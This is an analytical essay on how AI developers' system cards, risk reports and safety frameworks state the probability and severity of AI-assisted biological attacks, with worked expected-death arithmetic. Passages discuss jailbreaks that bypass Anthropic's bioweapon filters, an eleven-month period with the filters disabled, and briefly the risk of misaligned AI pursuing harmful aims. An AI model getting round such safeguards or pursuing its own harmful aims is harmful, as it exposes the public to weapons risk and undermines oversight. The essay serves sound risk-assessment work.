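# Probabilities and possibilities in published arguments about AI and biological weapons

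## What counts as a probability, a possibility and a casualty estimate

Biological weapons use viruses, bacteria or toxins to injure or kill people. Making one takes laboratory skill that few people have, and AI developers, governments and research institutes now study whether AI models make that skill available to more people. They publish their findings in several forms. A system card is the report that a developer releases with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company-wide plan for finding and reducing the most serious risks. California now requires the largest developers to publish one, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* A forecasting panel is a group of people, often specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions), who each estimate the probability of a future event. Think tanks and academies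 also publish reports, and a few researchers build quantitative models.

Writers in this field make very different kinds of claim about the same danger. Take two invented sentences:

> This model could help someone start an epidemic.

> There is a 0.6% chance that someone will start an epidemic next year with this model's help.

A reader of the "could" sentence learns that the writer has not ruled the danger out, which may be reason enough to look further. But the sentence is true whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million, so the reader cannot use it to compare the danger with seasonal influenza or judge what a precaution is worth.

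The percentage lets the reader calculate expected deaths. If such an epidemic would kill a million people, a 0.6% annual chance comes to 6,000 expected deaths a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance prevents 3,000 of them. The reader can also challenge the figure and ask why it is not 0.06%. One year without such an epidemic would not refute the forecast, which gives that outcome a 99.4% chance, but other people can score a forecaster's record once it includes many such figures. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, while anyone can check a predicted tenfold rise in damage against later losses.

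### Six kinds of claim

Several kinds of claim fall between a bare "could" and a figure for deaths. The table lists six kinds, from the least informative to the most. All the examples are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | "This model could help someone start an epidemic." | Any idea of how likely that is |
| Capability measurement | "The model answered 62% of the questions on a virology test; specialists answered 40%." | The link between the test and an attack |
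| Verbal likelihood | "The risk that someone starts an epidemic with this model's help is very low." | The number the writer had in mind |
| Conditional probability | "If the next model matches expert virologists, the chance that someone starts an epidemic next year with its help is 1%." | The chance that the condition comes true |
| Absolute probability | "The chance that someone starts an epidemic next year with a model's help is 0.6%." | The number of people who would die |
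| Expected deaths | "Epidemics that people start with a model's help will cause 6,000 expected deaths next year." | The spread between small outbreaks and enormous ones |

The table orders claims from least to most informative if true, regardless of how well they are supported. A capability measurement is near the top, although it comes from a test that somebody ran and scored. An estimate of expected deaths is at the bottom and may rest on half a dozen guesses. A single system card can contain several kinds of claim, so it makes sense to classify a document by its most informative claim about harm and then ask what evidence supports that claim.

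A conditional probability becomes an absolute one only when someone supplies the chance of the condition. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model matches expert virologists. If it does, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1%; if it does not, the chance is 0.2%. The absolute probability is then

(0.5 × 1%) + (0.5 × 0.2%) = 0.6%.

Anyone who quotes the 1% and drops the "if" overstates the risk by two thirds. With a less likely condition the error grows.

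Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls probability multiplied by consequence a simple but insufficient definition of risk. A 1% chance of 200,000 deaths and a 0.002% chance of 100 million deaths both come to 2,000 expected deaths. Someone who cares only about the average will treat them alike, but a risk-averse government may not, and it needs the probability of each size of loss as well as the expected deaths.

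### From capability to harm

Developers mostly measure what a model can do, but much has to happen before that capability leads to a death. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) divides the path into a hazard (a model with dangerous biological knowledge), an event (someone releases a weapon) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin classifies the capability as only a hazard because the same knowledge is also useful in medical research and may never lead to harm.

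To put a number on the whole path, an analyst needs at least five quantities:

- *N*, the number of people who try in a year
- *p*, the chance that each succeeds without AI
- *U*, the uplift, meaning how many times better a person's chance becomes with the model's help
- *f*, the chance that safeguards fail and the person gets that help
- *D*, the number of deaths if an attack succeeds

If everyone who tries also turns to the model, then

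expected deaths per year = *N* × *p* × [1 + *f* × (*U* − 1)] × *D*.

The bracket is there because safeguards that work reduce the attacker's chance of success to what it would be unaided, not to zero.

Suppose ten people try each year, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success without AI, and a successful attack kills 200,000. The baseline risk, which would exist if no one had built the model, is 10 × 0.001 × 200,000, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the model makes success five times more likely and its safeguards fail a quarter of the time, the bracket comes to 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. The fivefold uplift therefore doubles expected deaths to 4,000. This is the residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place, and half of it is the baseline risk. Without any safeguards, the total would be 10,000.

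Uplift also has limits. Suppose an attacker must both make a virus and release it without getting caught, and already succeeds at the laboratory work half of the time. Perfect laboratory help can then at most double the overall chance of success, whatever the model's test scores. An estimate can also be too low, because if news of the model persuades twice as many people to try, *N* doubles and the 4,000 becomes 8,000.

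In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) multiplies a chain of six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, their rate of success in the laboratory, their rate of success at the practical side of an attack, the share who would want to attempt one, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the deaths that follow. In one scenario, future AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. The number of capable people rises more than tenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. This is because most of the newly capable people have no doctorate in laboratory biology, and Righetti assumes that people without one attempt attacks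 at a much lower rate than people with one, even after allowing for some whom the technology itself would tempt.

An analyst who multiplies probabilities along a chain of steps must also estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Paté-Cornell gives the rule that the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. For example, people who set out to make a weapon may be more persistent than the average graduate, and persistent people succeed more often in a laboratory. If the analyst used the average graduate's success rate for them, the answer would be too low.

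### Death tolls and test scores that are not forecasts

Some of the most striking figures in these documents are thresholds used to define terms, not estimates of what will happen. In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

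These figures are severity thresholds that determine which harms a document covers. Neither is an estimate of how many people will die. OpenAI's threshold is many times higher than California's, but that doesn't mean OpenAI expects far more deaths than California's legislators do. Thresholds are easy to mistake for forecasts, partly because a vivid death toll tends to make people overlook how likely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect.

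Regulators can combine a severity bar with a limit on probability. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule that failures preventing an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The type of failure is the severity bar and the frequency is the limit on probability, whereas OpenAI's footnote sets only a severity bar.

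Even a careful analyst can confuse the two. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in the scenario above at about $100 billion, and suggests this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the $100 billion is an average that already includes the small probability of an attack, while OpenAI's definition concerns the size of the harm. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure, would meet that definition however unlikely it was.

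A score of 62% on a virology test is the share of questions a model answered correctly, not the probability of anything outside the test. A rise from 62% to 93% also doesn't mean that the danger has grown by half, because the extra questions may cover skills every attacker already has, or the one step at which attackers have always failed. Murray and colleagues point out that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what models can do but not for the risk itself, which also depends on who the attackers are and how they behave. Once models come close to full marks, the test can no longer distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one.

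Murray and colleagues propose using expert judgement to get from test scores to probabilities. They show specialists a task from a test and ask how likely a given step of an attack would be if a model could do that task and everything easier. They repeat the question at several levels of difficulty. The answers are specialists' opinions about conditional probabilities, and the test score shows only which of the conditions a model meets.

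### How readers understand words such as "possible" and "unlikely"

How much a verbal likelihood conveys depends on whether writer and reader attach similar numbers to the same words, and intelligence analysts have found that they often do not. In March 1951 the US intelligence community judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, having taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls asking the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

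Kent concluded that analysts should never attach an adjective to "possible". They should use the word alone, for something important whose chances nobody could estimate, to alert readers to make contingency plans. Kent added that readers might miss the alert if the writer had already dulled them with many trivial possibilities. By that standard, a possibility claim about biological weapons is evasive unless the writer truly cannot give odds.

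Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what numerical chances such expressions conveyed. They broadly agreed on "probably" and "unlikely". For "could", the most common answer was 50 chances in 100, but only 60% of the analysts came within ten points of it, and Wark required 70% for a consensus. "Might" and "possibly" also fell short. The 50 is doubtful evidence of what people meant, because Wark recorded each range as its midpoint, so someone who thought "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 was recorded as answering 50. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe a synthesis of 20 studies in which readers of "possible" split into two groups, one near zero and one near 50%. When they tested 19 language models on eleven such expressions, the models' answers also differed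 most for "possible".

Writers on AI and biological weapons mostly need words for low probabilities, and the evidence on how people interpret those words is the least reassuring. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) includes a pooled table of the percentages people assign to such phrases. "Very low chance" averages 14%, though from only 27 responses, and "very unlikely" averages about 12%, from more than 1,300. Few readers would take a "very low" risk of a deliberate epidemic to mean 14%. The subject surely lowers their estimate, but the phrase doesn't indicate by how much. For an attack that would kill a million people, a 14% probability means 140,000 expected deaths and a 0.1% probability means 1,000.

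The older vocabularies are too coarse for chances that small. The lowest step above impossibility on Kent's scale, "almost certainly not", stands for about 7%, give or take 5, and Wark's respondents could choose only multiples of ten. Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year is too low for either scheme. European drug regulators use "rare" on medicine labels to mean a chance between 0.01% and 0.1%. But Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies of lay readers and found that those readers took "rare" to mean about 10%, at least a hundred times too high. Other people err in the opposite direction. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, by European food-safety advisers, describes research in which people most often applied "unlikely" and "improbable" to outcomes that never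 happen.

The severity of an outcome can also affect which likelihood word a writer chooses. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, a study of Southeast Asian weather forecasters, those who judged an event's impact to be more severe also tended to put it in a higher likelihood category, although international guidelines treat the two judgements as independent. The study did not find a direct effect of changing the severity in Malaysia or the Philippines, and weather forecasting is very different from biosecurity. But if the same tendency exists in biosecurity, a word for how likely a catastrophe is may partly reflect how severe it would be.

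Printing the number beside the word helps readers interpret the word as intended. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and measured how far each person's numerical range for a phrase overlapped the official one. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw words alone and 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions helped much less. The order of word and number also seems to matter. In an experiment that the food-safety advisers cite, "unlikely (20% chance)" still drew people's answers towards the extreme end of the range, while "20% chance (unlikely)" produced answers spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

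## Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and, since February 2026, a risk report every three to six months. In each risk report, Anthropic considers all its models together, describes its safeguards and states its conclusion about each kind of catastrophic risk. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), has separate chapters on known biological and chemical weapons, which an individual or small group might make, and on novel ones, which would require a team with more money and expertise.

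Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk" across its models. But the February chapters on biological and chemical weapons contain few quantities, and none is the probability of an attack. The table classifies the main claims.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Potential magnitude | Clearly catastrophic, with past pandemics as examples (possibility claim) | Perhaps worse than any natural pandemic (possibility claim) |
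| Likelihood | AI "could materially increase" it (possibility claim) | "Highly unlikely" (verbal likelihood) |
| Capability | Plans written with Claude scored 2.53 times as high (capability measurement) | Experts' protocols had 5.6 critical failures on average (capability measurement) |
| Safeguards | A serious public failure on 1 day in 5 to 10, or less (probability of one step) | No safeguards aimed at this threat yet |
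| Verdict | "Very low but not negligible" (verbal likelihood) | Low, with substantial uncertainty (verbal likelihood) |

### Known weapons

Under "potential magnitude", Anthropic notes that pathogens have caused some of the most damaging catastrophes in history. In a footnote, it quotes estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population. These figures show how deadly natural pandemics can be, but they are not estimates of how many people an attack with a known pathogen would kill, and many attempts might kill nobody.

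The passage on likelihood is even weaker. Anthropic observes that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties with them. It writes that preliminary analysis suggests AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of such attacks, though with great uncertainty. A footnote to that sentence links to Righetti's model, which gives yearly probabilities and expected deaths. Anthropic repeats none of these figures, so readers have to follow the link to learn that "materially" might mean a sevenfold increase.

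Anthropic also argues that a biological attack would be so damaging that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are fairly rare. Whether that is true depends on how rare they are. If a successful attack kills ten million people, one such attack every thousand years comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, while one every ten million years comes to one.

Anthropic may have its own estimate of this probability. In an appendix, it writes that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and at other times reasons informally. The February chapters on weapons contain no such estimate. The chapter on sabotage by AI systems comes slightly closer to giving one. There, Anthropic says it prioritizes scenarios that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more, but it doesn't state the baseline, so the probability remains unknown.

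Anthropic judges Claude's contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons to be "very low but not negligible". It applies this phrase both to the risk its models add on top of other developers' models and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It calls the industry-wide level "absolute" risk, which is not an absolute probability in the sense used here. A whole industry presumably creates more risk than one company adds, so the phrase must cover a fairly wide range.

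### The planning trial behind the 2025 safeguards

The best-known result in the February report comes from a trial of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the test group had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control score. A group with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, averaged 42%, or 1.70 times. All participants still made critical errors.

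In the formula for expected deaths, *U* is the factor by which a person's chance of success rises. The figure of 2.53 is a poor substitute for it because this trial measured the quality of written plans. If one critical error is enough to make a plan fail, none of the plans written with Claude would have worked, and the higher scores reflect no increase in the chance of success. If attackers can find and fix their errors over several months, a better starting plan could help them more than the score suggests. Nobody in the trial tried to carry out a plan, so its results don't show which is closer to the truth.

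Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was an uplift of 2.8 times, which corresponds to a score of 70% when the control group scores 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, with a margin of error of 13 points either way. Its score could have been anywhere from 50% to 76%, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the control score, so the trial could not show which side of the threshold the model was on. The ratio also depends on the control group. If the controls had scored 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15 times, above the threshold, without any change in the model.

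The risk report lists the 2.8 in a table without explaining how Anthropic chose it or how many deaths an uplift of that size would correspond to. A threshold on uplift limits risk only if its author also fixes the other quantities that determine expected deaths, such as the number of people trying and the deaths per successful attack. In the previous section's invented example, with ten people trying each year and 200,000 deaths per successful attack, an uplift of 2.8 would add 3,600 expected deaths a year if there were no safeguards. With one person trying instead of ten, it would add 360. With ten people trying and ten million deaths per attack, it would add 180,000.

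Anthropic strengthened its safeguards even though the result was below the threshold. It released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters on dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic says in the risk report that it no longer felt comfortable ruling out the need for these protections, and elsewhere it calls the step precautionary. That is a coherent reason to act, but it is a claim about what is possible and doesn't show that the risk had passed any particular level.

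Anthropic has not repeated the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It compares its newest models with Claude Opus 4 on automated tests and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt. Recent Claude models scored about 0.9 on two long virology tasks with a threshold of 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a multiple-choice virology test, compared with 22% for human experts. Every Claude model Anthropic lists beats the experts on that test, so Anthropic now reports the score only to show the trend.

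Anthropic gives three reasons why it can't translate such results into real-world risk: it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters, and the tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that developers publish too little for anyone to work out what a result corresponds to, except for automatically graded question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations. In the planning trial, for example, a reader can't tell what a plan must contain to score 63% instead of 25%.

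### How often the safeguards fail

The only probability on this subject in the February report concerns the safeguards. The ASL-3 filters check what users ask and what Claude answers, and people sometimes find ways around them. Anthropic worries most about methods that work on nearly any question, preserve the model's abilities, and can be found with an internet search. It quotes an earlier analysis in which it expected such a method to be available on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10.

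Unlike "very low", this forecast can be tested against events. It allowed for roughly 18 to 36 days with such a method in a six-month period, "or less". By February, Anthropic knew of none in the previous six months or more, so the record so far is consistent with the forecast. However, Anthropic can only count the methods it hears about, and it took longer than it had hoped to fix the weaknesses that outside testers reported privately.

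The forecast is relevant to *f*, the chance that safeguards fail and an attacker gets help, but it doesn't measure the same thing. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need guidance over weeks or months. If so, occasional brief failures may be nearly useless to an attacker, and *f* could be far below 10%. If one conversation were enough, the same failures would matter much more, and *f* could be well above 20%. Anthropic thinks sustained help is far more likely to matter, but admits that it has no confident view. The blogger thezvi (2026), reviewing the second risk report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is worse but argues that an attacker might be missing only one or a few of the things they need, in which case a single conversation could make a large difference.

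Anthropic also lists seven other ways an attacker might get help, including theft of the model, and withholds one from publication. It describes the likelihood of most of the others in words, such as "overall unlikely, though not implausible". An estimate of *f* would have to include all seven.

### Novel weapons and the chain of unlikely steps

In Anthropic's account, the threat from novel weapons requires a well-resourced group to attempt an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon in violation of international agreements, succeed in developing it, and then release it on purpose or by accident. In February Anthropic called each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still prioritized the threat because the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19.

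This is expected-value reasoning, but it includes no numerical estimates. A large asteroid impact is also highly unlikely and enormously damaging, and governments decide how much to spend on preventing one by estimating how often such asteroids hit Earth.

In its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic supplied some of the missing numbers. As thezvi reports them, it put the chance that a given actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or lets it escape, at 5% to 20% per decade. For a single actor, the low and high ends multiply out to

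0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500.

Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the single-actor figures, as one would expect with about ten such actors.

That absolute probability is much more informative than "highly unlikely". Readers take the similar phrase "very unlikely" to mean about 12% on average, six times the top of Anthropic's range and 2,400 times the bottom. The numbers also let readers estimate expected deaths. According to thezvi, Anthropic anticipates damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. If that means 100 million deaths, Anthropic's range implies between 500 and 200,000 expected deaths a year. The case for giving this threat priority is overwhelming at 200,000 deaths a year, but at 500 it would have to compete with many ordinary dangers.

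The top of the range is 400 times the bottom because Anthropic multiplied together two tenfold ranges and a fourfold one. The plausible range for the product is probably narrower, because the three guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low unless they share some mistake.

Thezvi thinks even the top of the range is too low. One objection is that Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which seems inconsistent with a 1% to 10% chance that an actor makes an attempt. The two are compatible if most such programmes aim at something less destructive than a pandemic worse than COVID-19, so the disagreement depends partly on what counts as an attempt. Another objection is that pathogens have escaped by accident before, which makes 5% to 20% per decade look low for a weapon that already exists. More generally, thezvi argues that someone who is very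 unsure of a model should not treat the top of its range as a cautious estimate, because the model may be wrong.

The figures also describe the whole threat rather than the part Claude adds. An attempt's chance of success, thezvi suggests, depends on how much help AI gives. To isolate Claude's share, Anthropic would have to work through the chain both with and without the model and publish the difference.

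The evidence on Claude's abilities in this area is mixed. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates, but called the test a weak signal with no clear link to a threshold. In another trial, experts with doctorates tried to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out serious concern. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it useful for searching the literature and quickly producing many ideas, but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

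From this Anthropic concluded that the risk from novel weapons was low, with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from known weapons lower still, as "very low", even though it judged that its models might already give significant help with known weapons and could not yet do so with novel ones. The ratings therefore can't be simple likelihoods of an attack. Larger potential damage, greater uncertainty, or the lack of filters aimed at novel weapons could explain the difference, but Anthropic does not say how much weight it gave to each.

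Anthropic hesitates to extend the filters because they would also block useful medical and biological research. It is unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society as a whole. But it concludes that its AI development to date passes such a test, citing benefits that include its safety research and its advice to governments. The conclusion may be right, but Anthropic gives readers no figures to check for either side of the comparison.

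### What changed between "very low" and "low"

In August Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains why. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs, so nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months. In February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic wrote that it expected such periods to be rare.

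The wording doesn't show how large the correction is. As thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition here. The estimated risk could have doubled or risen a hundredfold.

The gap itself may have added very little. Suppose 50 million people use Claude, would-be attackers are no more common among the contractors than among other users, and the safeguards otherwise fail 10% of the time. Removing the filters for 50,000 people, or one user in a thousand, raises the average failure rate from 10% to 10.09%. The increase would be larger if attackers were more common among the contractors, but only a large concentration of them would change the total much. A better reason for a new word is that Anthropic missed this gap for a long time, so it now thinks it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about.

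The August report also raises another rating from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue harmful aims of their own, and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and raised it to reflect uncertainty. The misalignment change therefore reflected lower confidence in much the same argument, whereas the change for known weapons followed a discovery about the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, groups both changes as threat models that moved up without rising above "low". Probabilities would have let Anthropic distinguish them, for instance by leaving a central estimate where it was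 and widening the range around it.

Anthropic analyzes misalignment risk more formally than biological risk. According to thezvi, it defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation and divides it among three kinds of misalignment. The risk from each kind is the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is the same structure as the formula for expected deaths, but Anthropic describes the factors with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", which can't be multiplied. Thezvi calls the breakdown an accounting identity, true but of doubtful use to anyone who can't measure the parts. The argument about novel weapons is less formal but includes numbers. The February argument about known weapons has neither a formal breakdown nor a number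 for the harm, although Anthropic has more relevant test results for known weapons than for novel ones.

In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating in the February report's chapter on AI that automates research. METR had access to unpublished material. The review does not cover biology, but it shows that outsiders can test whether a verbal rating follows from the evidence, even when they can't test the rating's accuracy.

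Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets the rules for risk reports, requires outside review only when a report both covers models that can largely automate AI research and has significant redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review at other times. According to The Next Web, the Trust had not requested one for the August report. The policy requires Anthropic to analyse the remaining risk for each threat and explain why the benefits justify it, but does not require it to state a probability.

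### A new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic revised its capability threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. In February, a model would have crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors obtain and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the current policy, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It crosses the threshold if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists.

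Anthropic also changed the severity criterion, from damage "far beyond" COVID-19 to consequences "comparable to or worse than" it. The new threshold therefore requires less harm but more ability. Since neither requirement comes with a probability, readers cannot tell whether the new threshold marks a higher or lower level of risk. A model that doubled a skilled team's chance of success without replacing the specialist would stay below the threshold, however many expected deaths it added.

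Anthropic's current models may be in roughly that position. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic thought the models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but that they did not meet the new threshold. In thezvi's view, replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but Anthropic may miss other routes to the same harm if it considers only that one.

Anthropic's system cards also describe what its models can do. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said the models had reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it introduced protections against both. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses this case to argue for warning levels between the thresholds, so that outsiders can see why a developer acts before a model crosses one. Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos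 5.1 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold either. Its claim about known weapons has become firmer since February, when it said only that its models "potentially" met that threshold. None of these statements measures the likelihood of an attack, which could have risen or fallen over the same months.

Reviewers also disagree about how to interpret the test results in these cards. The evidence for Mythos 5 looked like considerable uplift to thezvi, but Anthropic discounted it by citing the model's weak strategic judgement. That weakness may be less reassuring than Anthropic suggests, because an attacker held back by a lack of technical knowledge may not need strategic advice.

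### Observed misuse and the missing rate

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers people and groups whom Anthropic saw abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such records might be a better guide to *N*, the number of people who try, than laboratory tests are, but the report's case studies of hacking are only a selection. In them, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the additional harm that people caused with AI, judged by speed, scale and depth, whereas the planning trial measured a ratio of scores.

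An analyst can't calculate a rate from a selection of cases without also knowing the total number of attempts, the number of users who made them, and roughly how many Anthropic missed. Even from a good rate for hacking, an analyst could infer little about biological weapons, because far fewer people want them and they take much longer to make.

Anthropic's review of the eleven-month gap in its filters comes closer to giving a rate of misuse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during the gap, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served either good or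 bad purposes.

Finding no clear case among about 50,000 people puts a rough ceiling on the rate. By a common statistical rule, if a search finds no cases among *n* people, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 50,000. At that rate, a hundred million users would include 6,000 people seeking help with a weapon, so the finding rules out very little.

The contractors were not typical users either. Outside firms had vetted them, although not always well, and most presumably did not know the filters were off. Anthropic could run the same kind of search on a random sample of ordinary conversations and publish the number of serious attempts it found, the size of the sample and the share of planted test cases the search caught. Analysts would then have a measured starting point for *N*.

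## OpenAI's frameworks and the laws that ask for risk estimates

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rates what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's ratings, such as "very low", describe the risk that remains once its safeguards are working. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, and then whether its safeguards are good enough for release. A model with High capability might still pose a risk that Anthropic would call very low if its safeguards were excellent.

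An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI dropped them because they had played no part in how it ran the framework.

### How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track

OpenAI tests its major models for a dangerous capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
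- *Severe*: a plausible scenario reaches OpenAI's severity bar, with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: with the tools of about 2021, the same kind of attacker could not have caused the same harm at the same cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

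OpenAI judges that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research all meet the five criteria. None of the criteria sets a minimum probability, so a danger could meet all five no matter how improbable it was.

Likelihood may still affect the list indirectly. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list for further research, noting that much of the necessary information is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. Both facts make an attack less likely as well as harder to study.

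OpenAI says it set a high severity threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. But among risks that meet the threshold, a larger one may deserve less attention if it is much less likely. A one-in-a-million annual chance of a million deaths amounts to one expected death a year, while a 1% annual chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to 50.

### Likelihood at the High and Critical thresholds

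A model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

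OpenAI describes the harm that concerns it at each threshold. For High, this is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, with no death toll given. The Critical threshold concerns a new threat that "could cause millions of deaths", but OpenAI doesn't say how likely that is. A reader can't calculate expected deaths for either threshold from these descriptions, because the calculation needs both a probability and a death toll.

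The table lists the main places where OpenAI uses the language of likelihood in the framework.

| Subject | OpenAI's words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to track | "possible to identify a causal pathway" | Possibility claim |
| Which models to test | "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | Verbal likelihood, about the model and not an attack |
| Harm at the High threshold | "Significantly increased likelihood and frequency" | Verbal comparison with an unstated baseline |
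| Harm at the Critical threshold | "could cause millions of deaths" | Possibility claim |
| Whether to release a model | "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Verbal standard with no stated level |

OpenAI gives no number for any of these, although it writes in the introduction that it evaluates "the likelihood that severe harms could actually occur" after taking its safeguards into account.

"Significantly increased likelihood" comes closest to a forecast, but it doesn't give the starting probability or how much it was multiplied. Tripling the yearly chance of an attack adds 0.2 percentage points if the chance was 0.1%, and ten points if it was 5%.

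The "net new" criterion also makes the numbers harder to estimate. The formula for expected deaths multiplies *p*, an attacker's chance of success without AI, by the uplift *U*. If novices had no chance with the tools of 2021, *p* is zero, and the product is zero however large *U* is. The analyst must then estimate a novice's chance of success with AI directly, or count the people who have become capable, as Righetti does.

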